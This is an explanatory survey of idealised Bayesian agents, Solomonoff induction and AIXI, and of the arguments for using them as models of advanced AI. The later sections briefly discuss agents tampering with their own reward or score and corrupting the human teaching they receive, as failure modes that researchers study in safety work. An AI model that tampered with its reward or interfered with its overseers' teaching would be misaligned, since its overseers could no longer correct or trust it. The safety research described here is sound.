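# Idealised Bayesian agents as models of advanced AI, and the argument that intelligent agents converge toward Bayesian reasoning

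## What an idealised Bayesian agent is, and three claims made about it

An idealised Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a reasoner that also acts. It assigns a probability to every hypothesis it can represent, revises those probabilities by a fixed rule when it receives evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected value. It has all the time and memory it needs. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have long used such agents to describe rational belief and choice.

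The best-known version of the model in AI research is AIXI, an agent that weighs every environment a computer program could generate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation, but some researchers study it as the limit that AI systems would approach as they grow more capable. Some also argue that capable agents will come under pressure to reason as Bayesians do, because departing from Bayesian reasoning makes them lose something they want. These claims need separate evidence, but they all presuppose the same small piece of probability theory.

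### Credence, evidence and choice

Bayesians represent how firmly someone holds a belief as a credence, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two urns stand behind a screen. One holds eight red balls and two blue, and the other holds two red and eight blue. Someone flips a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a ball from it. Let H be the hypothesis that the ball came from the mostly red urn, and let E be the evidence that the ball is red.

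Before the draw the agent's credence in H is 0.5. This is its prior. A red ball has probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false; statisticians call these two numbers likelihoods. With the prior, they fix how probable a red ball was to begin with:

$$P(E) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

The ball turns out to be red. Bayes' rule gives the new credence in H, the posterior:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.8$$

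The philosopher Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2022), describes the same step without the formula. Write down the agent's credence in each way things could be before the draw:

| | Red ball (E) | Blue ball (not E) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly red urn (H) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mostly blue urn (not H) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A red ball rules out the right-hand column, so the credences there drop to zero. The remaining two, 0.4 for H and 0.1 for its rival, sum to only 0.5, so the agent doubles them to 0.8 and 0.2. This keeps H four times as probable as its rival. If the ball had been blue, the credence in H would have fallen to 0.2. If the ball is put back and a second draw from the same urn is also red, the credence in H rises to about 0.94.

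Bayes' theorem only relates the credences an agent holds at one time. A Bayesian agent also follows a rule for changing them, which philosophers call conditionalisation. When it learns E, it adopts its old credence in H given E as its new credence in H.

Credences alone do not move anything. To act, the agent also needs a utility, a number for how much it values each outcome, and it picks the act $a$ with the highest expected utility over the possible states $s$:

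$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a, s)$$

Suppose a ticket costs £6 and pays £10 if H is true, and the agent values each pound equally. Before the draw, the expected gain from buying the ticket is 0.5 × £10 − £6 = −£1, so the agent declines. After it sees a red ball, the expected gain is 0.8 × £10 − £6 = £2, so it buys the ticket.

These rules don't determine the agent's goals or its prior. An agent that wanted to lose money would do the same calculation and refuse the ticket after seeing the red ball. The original version of AIXI maximises an external reward signal, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to any continuous utility function. A coin supplied the prior in this example, but usually there is no such source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, can follow the rules and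 become either more confident or less confident that the next one will be black, depending on their prior.

The ideal therefore has three parts: coherent credences (ones that obey the axioms of probability), updating by Bayes' rule, and choice by expected value. An agent can have some of these without the others. If it sees the red ball and moves to 0.6 for H and 0.4 for not-H, its credences are coherent before and after, but it has broken Bayes' rule. If it ignores the ball and continues to refuse the ticket at 0.5, it chooses by expected value but has not updated on the evidence.

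*Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (Levy, 2023) describes an experiment in which subjects judged how a tower of bricks would behave. They rated "the tower falls and the red bricks land in front of the blue ones" as more probable than one of its two parts alone, which no coherent set of credences allows, even though they were plainly responding to what they saw.

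Some designers want to build a Bayesian predictor without the third part, choosing actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the organisation LawZero proposes training a system that approximates the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language and pursues no outcome of its own.

### What the idealisation grants

A person can work through the urn problem with a pencil, but the general agent needs five things that no person or machine fully has.

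An idealised Bayesian agent needs unlimited computation. The urn problem has four cells, but a problem with thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion. The agent must hold a credence in each cell and rescale them all after every observation.

An idealised Bayesian agent must know every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, if it is 98% confident that California will be a US state in 2100, it must be at least 98% confident that the United States will exist in 2100. That consequence is easy to see, but coherence also requires the agent to know those that would take a mathematician a century to prove.

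The agent also starts with its full list of hypotheses and never adds to it. Conditionalisation only scales existing credences, so a hypothesis that starts with none never gains any. Suppose a third urn behind the screen held only red balls, and the agent had not thought of it. After twenty red draws in a row, with each ball replaced before the next draw, the agent would be almost certain that the balls came from the mostly red urn, even though the all-red urn would explain the draws far better.

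The textbook ideal assumes that the agent is certain of its evidence. After conditionalising on E, the agent gives "the ball was blue" a credence of exactly zero from then on, even if the light was poor. More general rules allow for uncertain evidence. An agent that is only 90% sure it saw red can take a weighted average of its two possible posteriors and end at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The idealised agent also stands outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates this with two characters. Alexei acts on his universe from outside and observes the results. Emmy is part of hers, so her own choice is part of what she is trying to predict. She is also too small to store an accurate, detailed model of her environment. Every real AI system is in Emmy's position. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is one attempt to build a Bayesian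 theory for agents like her.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that Bayesian agents matter for AI may mean any of three claims. The method claim is that we can learn something about advanced AI by studying idealised Bayesian agents. The normative claim is that Bayesian reasoning is the standard by which any reasoner should be judged. The convergence claim is that agents will come closer to Bayesian reasoning as they become more capable. People often make these claims together, but accepting one doesn't require accepting the others.

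The method claim is the most modest of the three. Yudkowsky (2015), a writer on AI risk, compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere in physics, which is unrealistic but which one has to be able to picture before moving on to harder cases. One can study AIXI for this purpose without predicting that real agents will come to resemble it or believing that they should.

Levy accepts the normative claim without accepting the convergence claim. He takes Bayes' rule as the standard for epistemic rationality (working out what is true), as opposed to instrumental rationality (reaching one's goals). But he argues that even a successful Bayesian model of the human mind would not show that people meet this standard. In the models he discusses, the brain draws one or a few random samples where a physicist's simulation would draw a great many, and such a crude approximation leaves room for ordinary fallacies.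 Someone could agree with all of this and still doubt that the standard helps anyone understand a particular machine, so the normative claim does not imply the method claim either.

Someone can also consistently accept the convergence claim and reject the norm. They might expect companies to train ever more Bayesian systems because such systems score well on the companies' tests, but deny that a scientist or a court ought to reason that way. The convergence claim doesn't guarantee the method claim either, because a system can move toward a limit throughout its use and still stay too far from it for theorems about the limit to predict its behaviour.

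The convergence claim can mean two things. The first is that one can define on paper a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI. The second is a forecast about AI, that the systems companies actually train will form such a sequence. A commenter drew this distinction when AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organisation, announced itself in July 2026. He found the first claim plausible but saw little reason to believe the second.

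### Weak and strong Bayesianism

The word "Bayesian" can be confusing because it refers to both a set of statistical methods and a philosophy. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2017) drew the distinction that much of the online debate now uses. Weak Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning. Strong Bayesianism is the view that they are the single correct way to do any kind of inductive inference, and that other methods work only insofar as they are Bayesian underneath. The blogger compares these other methods to willow bark, which works because of the aspirin in it. He names the physicist E. T. Jaynes and Yudkowsky as strong Bayesians.

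Strong Bayesianism combines the normative claim with an explanation of why successful methods work. A weak Bayesian need not accept any of the three claims; a statistician, for example, can fit Bayesian models without having an opinion about superintelligence.

Several readers replied that strong Bayesianism was a strawman. One defended the Bayesian laws as truths about ideal reasoning that are useful even to people who cannot follow them exactly, and compared them to a theorem that logicians use even though it describes a machine no one can build. nostalgebraist answered that putting a real problem into the form the laws require takes time and effort, which the decision must take into account. Unless the full list of hypotheses and all the logical relations between them are already available, an optimality theorem that assumes the list does not show that drawing it up is worthwhile. This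 objection is strong against anyone who offers the ideal as a procedure, but much weaker against someone who uses it only as a model, as most work on AIXI does.

### Who holds what

People who work on AIXI agree on the method claim. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that large neural networks are biased toward simple explanations and AIXI has an idealised form of that bias. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, while conceding that neither is computable. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student who works on AIXI, defends AIXI in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026) as a useful frame for thinking about very capable systems, and warns readers that his career gives him a reason to think so. He says that researchers in agent foundations, the abstract theory of what agents are, often use AIXI as an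 example of how not to model an agent, while several prominent machine-learning researchers view it favourably.

Richard Ngo rejects both the normative claim and the method claim. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), he objects to using the ideal as a guide to artificial general intelligence, but not to Bayesian statistics. Ngo argues that simulating every logically possible universe is a different kind of activity from thinking, and that we should not expect to learn much about thinking from a reasoner that does it.

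The convergence claim has fewer outright defenders. One is AIXI Labs, which states that reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning over long horizons will converge "towards some version of AIXI" as they grow more powerful. The organisation adds that the claim still needs a more rigorous footing, and that it is unsure what path the agents will take or how close to AIXI they will get. Wyeth, one of its founders, provisionally falls back on the method claim alone, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to express the problem of aligning a superintelligence. The announcement calls this a "modest stance".

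Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, are more guarded. They say a learner with unlimited resources is "naturally Bayesian" because it can commit to a prior over all programs at the outset. A limited learner can't do this and has to keep coming up with new hypotheses, so they expect practical methods to mix Bayesian updating with the frequentist practice of proposing a hypothesis and then testing it. They also cite preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate the unlimited ideal. Ebtekar belongs to AIXI Labs, so the paper and the announcement should not count as independent sources.

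Philosophers mostly debate Bayesianism as a norm for reasoning. Levy describes it as widely accepted in epistemology and the philosophy of science. Loewer (1998), in *Probability theory and epistemology*, reports two criticisms. Some critics say that no one has precise credences or could satisfy the Bayesian conditions, while others say the conditions are so weak that almost any reasoning can be made to fit them. Both criticisms also apply to machines. If the first is right, real systems may never get near the ideal, and if the second is right, getting near it may mean very little.

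Several questions remain open. The first is what AIXI computes and what can be proved about it. The second is what an agent loses by breaking Bayes' rule, and whether that loss is large enough, and visible enough to a learner, to bring the agent back to the rule. The third is whether partly approximating the ideal helps an agent or can make it worse. The assumptions granted so far may also fail, since a real learner may lack the true hypothesis, the time to work out what its hypotheses imply, or a clear boundary between itself and the world. The last question, which needs experiments, is whether a trained network that starts at 0.5 and sees evidence like the red ball actually moves to 0.8.

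## Solomonoff induction and AIXI, the models with unlimited computation

AIXI consists of a predictor and a planner, and the mathematics of the predictor is much better developed. The predictor works like the agent with the two urns, but with infinitely many hypotheses. The urn agent forecasts the next ball by averaging the two urns' probabilities of red, 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by its current credences, so it doesn't have to decide first which urn it is facing. After it draws one red ball and puts it back, those credences are also 0.8 and 0.2, so it gives a second red ball a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

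### Bayesian mixtures and how much they can lose

A predictor that averages in this way is a Bayesian mixture. Let each hypothesis $\mu_i$ assign a probability $\mu_i(x)$ to every finite sequence $x$ of observations, and give it a prior weight $w_i$ above zero, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

The probability of the next symbol is the mixture's probability for the sequence with that symbol added, divided by its probability for the sequence so far. This division also does the updating, because a hypothesis that has predicted badly contributes almost nothing to either probability.

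A common way to score such forecasts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit if the outcome was given probability 0.5, and zero if it was given probability 1. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so a predictor's losses on $x$ add up to $-\log \xi(x)$. Its regret against a hypothesis is its total loss minus the hypothesis's total loss on the same sequence.

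Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the proof that this regret has a ceiling. It takes two lines:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

$$-\log \xi(x) - \bigl(-\log \mu_i(x)\bigr) \le -\log w_i$$

The first line holds because $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$ is one term in the sum and no term is negative. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the second line.

So the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a given hypothesis by at most minus the log of that hypothesis's prior weight. In the urn case each hypothesis has a weight of 1/2, so the limit is one bit. After two red balls the mixture is about 0.9 bits behind the mostly red hypothesis, and it never falls a full bit behind, however many more red balls follow. For a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1024, the limit is 10 bits, however long the sequence is. If the hypothesis is a 100-bit program with a weight of $2^{-100}$, the limit is about 100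 bits, which over a million symbols is 0.0001 bits per symbol. Doubling the number of equally weighted hypotheses raises the limit for each by only one bit.

The bound holds on every sequence, but it only compares the mixture with its hypotheses, so if they all predict badly, the mixture may too. To show that its forecasts become correct, one has to assume realisability, meaning that the true process is one of the hypotheses. The mixture's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, a result that rests on a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. For a fair coin, the forecasts converge to 0.5, the best possible forecast. The mixture may never single out the true hypothesis, since two hypotheses that agree about all future observations can share the weight forever.

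### Solomonoff's prior

Both results leave open which hypotheses to include and how to weight them. Treating every possible sequence as equally probable doesn't work, because an agent that does so never learns anything, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with a counting argument. Whatever bits the agent has seen, exactly half of the sequences consistent with them continue with a 0, so the probability it assigns to a 0 stays at 0.5.

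Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed in 1964 to use computer programs as the hypotheses. Take a universal machine, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. A particular program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior probability for a sequence $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as

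$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the machine and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024 and a 30-bit program has roughly a billionth. The lengths depend on the programming language, and so the prior does too.

Catt illustrates the idea with the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. They could be the start of π or of the fraction 355/113, among endless other sequences. Both continue with a 2 and first differ at the eighth digit, which is 6 for π and 9 for the fraction. Until then, the programs for both stay in the sum, each with a weight determined by its length. Once a digit contradicts a program, that program is permanently removed. For example, a program that prints these six digits and then only zeros is removed at the seventh digit.

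Solomonoff also proved a bound on how fast his predictor learns. Suppose some program can compute the probabilities of the source that generates the sequence, and let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program, called the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. For an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, the expected squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities add up to at most $K \ln(2)/2$. If $K$ is 100, the sum is at most about 35. The expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by more than 0.1 is therefore below 3,500, though the bound doesn't determine when those misses occur.

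Solomonoff's prior includes programs that print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. It cannot exclude them because no general method can identify all of them in advance. Such a method would solve the halting problem (the problem of telling whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. Suppose that, of the total weight of the programs that fit the data so far, half belongs to programs that print a 0 next, 40% to programs that print a 1, and 10% to programs that never print again. The probabilities of 0 and 1 then add up to 0.9. An assignment whose probabilities can fall short of 1 in this way is called a semimeasure.

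Researchers disagree about what the missing tenth of the probability means. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* works out what follows if an agent treats it as a chance of dying. Sterkenburg doubts this interpretation, because a sequence that can encode anything could also encode the end of the world. He regards semimeasures mainly as a technical device for getting a class of hypotheses that an algorithm can list.

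### Why no computer can run it

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. The argument applies to any computable predictor proposed as universal.

We can use any predictor that a computer can run to generate a sequence of 0s and 1s. At each step, the next symbol is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability given the sequence so far, or 0 if it assigns both a probability of 0.5. The predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 0.5, so it loses at least one bit per symbol, or at least a million bits after a million symbols.

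Yet the sequence is computable, because a program consisting of the predictor plus a few extra lines generates it. Another predictor that contained this program could predict the sequence without error. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff's predictor learns all of them, so no program can compute its forecasts.

A program can still approach them. It runs all programs side by side for longer and longer, and whenever one prints an output that begins with $x$, it adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$. A forecast, however, is one such total divided by another, and the ratio can go up as well as down. The forecasts are only limit-computable, which means that some procedure produces guesses that converge to the right answer, but no procedure can determine in general how close the current guess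 is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) equates this with having an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment and still give an answer. Whether a given program ever stops is also limit-computable. A procedure can answer "no", keep running the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. It changes its answer at most once, but there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final.

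Sterkenburg argues that this is less reassuring than it sounds. Anyone who has to make a forecast must stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it as it does to any other. This seems right as an objection to calling the approximation universal, but it doesn't affect the regret bound. A mixture over a limited set of programs that all produce their forecasts in time is computable, and the same bound holds for its regret relative to each of those programs.

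### From predicting to acting

The theory of acting is much harder than the theory of prediction because an agent's actions, unlike a weather forecaster's predictions, change what it observes. The agent also sees the results of only the actions it takes.

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. If the task is chess, the reward could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. An environment is now a program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line:

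$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum runs over the programs $q$ that, with the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input, print exactly these observations and rewards. The early part of that record has already happened, so any program that gets it wrong drops out. All of AIXI's learning consists of this elimination.
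- Each remaining program counts with its weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, as in Solomonoff's prior.
- The square bracket is the total reward from now until $m$, the last cycle of the agent's life.
- The other sums average over everything the environment might send back, and each "max" picks the best action at a later cycle. They alternate because the agent will choose each later action after it has seen the response to the one before.
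- The "arg max" at the far left returns the action to take now. The agent takes it, receives a real observation and reward, and repeats the whole calculation.

Hutter obtains environments with real randomness as mixtures of deterministic ones, so they need no separate treatment. A case with only two possible environments shows how the formula also determines when the agent experiments, without a separate rule for it.

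An agent has ten rounds and two slot-machine arms. Arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent gives each possibility a prior probability of 0.5. In the first round B has an expected payoff of only 0.5, so an agent that looked one round ahead would pull A, and would do the same in every later round, for a total of 6. The Bayes-optimal agent works out what it would do after each possible result of trying B. If B pays 1, it stays with B and collects 10. If B pays 0, it switches to A and collects 0.6 in each of the remaining nine rounds, or 5.4. Trying B first is therefore worth

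$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 5.4 = 7.7$$

The agent accepts an expected loss of 0.1 in the first round because the information it gains is worth far more over the remaining nine rounds.

The same calculation can also lead an agent never to try B. If its initial credence that B is the good kind is only 0.1, trying B has an expected reward of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.86. This is less than 6, so the agent pulls A ten times. If B was good, the agent loses 4 points and never finds out. With fourteen rounds instead of ten, trying B would have had a slightly higher expected reward than always pulling A. But an agent that discounts distant rewards behaves as though its horizon were short, however long it lives.

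AIXI makes this calculation over all programs at once, and the formula ignores computation time. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, counts only the cycles of interaction an agent needs, and gives decryption as an example. A public key contains the product of two large primes, and a short program can recover the secret message by searching for them. The search would take impractically long on a real computer, but AIXI has very little to learn because the program is short.

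### What is and is not proved about AIXI

AIXI is defined to maximise expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by its own prior. The Legg-Hutter score, the intelligence measure in *From AGI to ASI*, is an average with the same weights, so AIXI gets the highest score by definition.

Its predictions also converge to the true ones, but only along the path it follows, and this doesn't guarantee that it earns as much as it could. The agent with a credence of 0.1 in arm B correctly predicts a payoff of 0.6 from arm A every round, but it may be missing out on another 0.4 a round by never trying arm B.

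No comparable version of the regret bound for prediction holds for reward, and two small examples in Hutter's 2003 paper explain why. In the first, only one of a very large number of possible outputs earns a reward, so the agent is in effect guessing a password. If the password has 20 bits, a predictor that sees it repeatedly loses about 20 bits before learning it. An agent that has to find it by trial may need more than a million attempts, because a wrong guess rules out only itself. In the second example, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. There are two possible worlds, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. Whatever an agent does first, it does as badly as possible in one of them. No agent can therefore do well in every computable environment, so this limit is not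 a flaw specific to AIXI.

Theorists have looked for some weaker property that singles AIXI out. Hutter proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class of environments. Even a policy that always takes the same action qualifies, because some environment rewards that action and punishes everything else. Pareto optimality is more informative in prediction, where *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that, under some measures of error, every other predictor does worse than the universal mixture in at least one environment.

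A more useful positive result holds for narrower classes of environment. If some policy's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in a class as its lifetime grows, then a Bayesian agent with a mixture over that class achieves this too. Hutter lists slot-machine problems, repeated games and environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes as classes of this kind. The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI's class includes the heaven and hell environments.

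The stronger hope was that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, judged from the situation its earlier actions had left it in. This property is called strong asymptotic optimality, and a bad first step into hell would not rule it out. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers conjectured that AIXI has the property, but this turned out to be false in general. With some universal priors, AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour. Catt credits Laurent Orseau with showing in 2010 that AIXI with a fixed prior cannot converge to the optimum in all computable environments. AIXI fails, as it did with arm B, because it stops exploring once further exploration no longer seems worthwhile. Catt's overview also states that AIXI will eventually act as well as the best agent for its environment, but the negative results he then lists show that this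 is not true in general.

The agent can avoid this problem by exploring more than the Bayesian calculation recommends. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. An agent that gives arm B a credence of 0.1 will therefore sometimes try it. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in the mean, which is somewhat weaker than the property AIXI lacks. Catt and his co-authors designed another exploring agent, Inq, that has the strong version.

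"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proves that in a world with traps, any asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, because it has to keep trying things and sooner or later tries something from which it can't recover. The paper's agent Mentee explores only by following a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. It gives up asymptotic optimality, and in small grid worlds with traps it did better than the agents that have it. AIXI lacks asymptotic optimality because it is reluctant to explore, but a sensible designer might not want that guarantee in a world with traps.

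AIXI is also harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter's 2012 article called it limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that by default it isn't. When two actions are very close in value, improving the estimates can keep changing which one ranks higher, so the choice may never settle. Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable agent that avoids this problem by accepting any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. No program that AIXI considers can compute AIXI itself, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it.

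### Attempts at a computable AIXI

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the paper in which Hutter introduced the theory, already contained a version with limits on time and program length. Hutter developed this version as AIXI*tl* in a 2003 paper. The designer sets limits on program length ($l$), running time per cycle ($t$), and the length of mathematical proofs. The agent first searches through every possible proof up to the length limit and keeps the programs of length at most $l$ that it proves never overestimate the reward they will get. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs for up to $t$ steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

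Hutter proved that this agent is at least as good as any program within the limits that can justify its actions with estimates of this kind. The result excludes programs that act brilliantly but have no short proof to support their estimates. The time per cycle grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. With $l$ at 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, there are about $10^{30}$ programs to run. A computer running a billion billion of them every second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action. Hutter expected the initial search for proofs to take far longer.

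MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, gives up AIXI's universality so that it can run on a real computer. It replaces the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, a data compression technique that averages over every model in which the next symbol depends on at most a fixed number of recent symbols, with more weight on simpler models. The models form a tree, which lets the algorithm compute the average without visiting them one by one. The result is a real Bayesian mixture, and the regret bound applies to it, though only against models with a short memory. For planning, the agent replaces AIXI's search through every possible future with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some futures and samples more often from the actions that have looked promising.

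The same agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. In 2012 Hutter thought this had finally answered the complaint that the theory was only a theory. He added that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned the hundreds of other 1980s arcade games in the same way, and that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might do it. But a neural network was first to learn many such games. The agent that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, which Catt gives as his Atari 2600 example when he lists successes on games, learned dozens of them without a Bayesian mixture. Some later attempts to approximate Solomonoff induction also use neural networks, training them to imitate it.

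## Reasons for studying an agent that cannot be built

The agents that learned the Atari games owed little to AIXI, and few developers try to build a capable system by approximating its formula. (A startup called Q Labs is an exception, according to a comment from AIXI Labs.) People who study AIXI therefore need another reason to think they can learn from it about machines that work differently, and they have offered several. Some concern what no machine could do, while others concern how a capable machine would behave or how to build a safe one. An argument that helps with one of these questions may be useless for another.

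### Setting computation aside

The simplest argument is that a computer with unlimited time and memory can run any program a real computer can, so a problem that can't be solved with unlimited computation can't be solved with less. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, have long used this argument to separate problems that need faster computers from problems that need a new idea.

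With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end, so the programmer's job is to approximate that on a real machine. But even with unlimited computing power, nobody knows how to write a program that reliably does what its designers would want, because nobody can say exactly what it should search for.

The argument doesn't cover problems that computing power itself creates. If a game-playing agent is too weak to tamper with its own score, its designers can safely let it maximise that score. If an unlimited agent goes wrong by tampering, that is a warning about strong agents and may not apply to weak ones.

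Researchers also use an unlimited agent because they need something definite to prove theorems about. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that "future AI" is an informal idea, and that any analysis of it lacks rigour until someone replaces it with a well-defined algorithm. They know of no better candidate, so they accept an algorithm that no computer could run. AIXI Labs says it would rather study efficient, provably correct algorithms, if any existed for environments this general. But requiring an algorithm to be fast in the worst case rules out most of these environments, and AI has mostly succeeded by learning heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case.

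Wyeth takes the modest stance that AIXI is the smallest model rich enough to state the alignment problem. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning usually assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it can learn by trying everything. AIXI's hypotheses, however, include worlds where some mistakes are final. AIXI Labs wants to ask how people in such a world can teach a very capable agent to act for them without the agent corrupting the teaching.

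In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth writes that AIXI gives a designer roughly the same access as a language model does. Developers can't read most of a trained network's internal workings, but they can see its predictions and use rewards to train it further. He concedes that the match gets worse after this further training, because the resulting system's plans aren't explicit, as they are in AIXI's formula.

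A model of alignment seems to need irreversible mistakes and a teaching process that the agent can interfere with. But nobody has proved that this requires a model as large as AIXI. The two-world example of heaven and hell contains an irreversible mistake and needs no universal prior.

### Looking for failures in the agent being approximated

Michael Cohen, who has spent most of his career on safety in the AIXI setting, makes a more ambitious argument. An agent can achieve its goals only if its model of the world is fairly accurate, with errors about as small as a person's. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include the truth also ends up with an accurate model, so it and a competent agent will make nearly the same predictions.

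Suppose that the Bayesian version of some design, such as rewarding an agent whenever its user presses a button, is dangerous. A real agent built this way will either predict too badly to be competent or predict about as well as the Bayesian version. In the second case, Cohen expects it to be dangerous too, unless there is a particular reason why slightly worse predictions would lead it to avoid dangerous plans. The failure is much easier to spot in a mathematical model than in a real system, so he recommends looking for it in the model first.

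The argument establishes that the two agents will agree about what is going to happen, but not that they will want the same outcomes. It also assumes that a real agent has a separable goal, world-model and planner, as AIXI does. If a trained network doesn't divide in this way, it is unclear what it would mean for the network and the Bayesian agent to be built on the same idea.

### Theory that came before the machines

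*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 opinion article in Communications of the ACM, defends the method with historical examples. Exploratory engineering is the study of what a device could do when no one can build it yet. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that known physics would allow all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica to be written on the head of a pin. No laboratory could do it then, but in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Rocket scientists worked out the requirements of spaceflight before Sputnik, and Alan Turing described the capabilities and limits of mechanical computers several years before anyone built one.

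The article's closest parallel to AI safety comes from computer security. In 1973 Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. Security researchers then worked on the problem. The article suggests that AIXI-like agents could help identify AI safety problems in the same way.

The paper applies the method to finite versions of AIXI, which assume that the environment contains a finite amount of information. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so nobody could build it even in principle. The paper also reports a result by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring about agents whose memory the environment can alter. In some such situations, a very simple agent that acts partly at random can outperform the most intelligent possible agent that never acts at random.

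The method suited these historical cases better than it suits AI. Feynman and the rocket scientists reasoned from well-tested laws that every physical device obeys, but no such law determines what a capable learning machine must be like. The article also lists only successes. Turing is the best precedent, since he too studied an imaginary machine, one with an unlimited supply of tape. His proof that no program can solve the halting problem applies to every real computer, because none can do anything his machine can't. But lesser machines share the ideal machine's limits without necessarily behaving like it, so knowledge of Turing's machine is very little help in predicting what a particular laptop will do.

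### The ideal as a benchmark

An ideal agent can also serve as a standard for measuring algorithms that don't resemble it. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, measures an algorithm by its Bayesian regret, which is how much lower its expected reward is than that of an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start, averaged over a prior.

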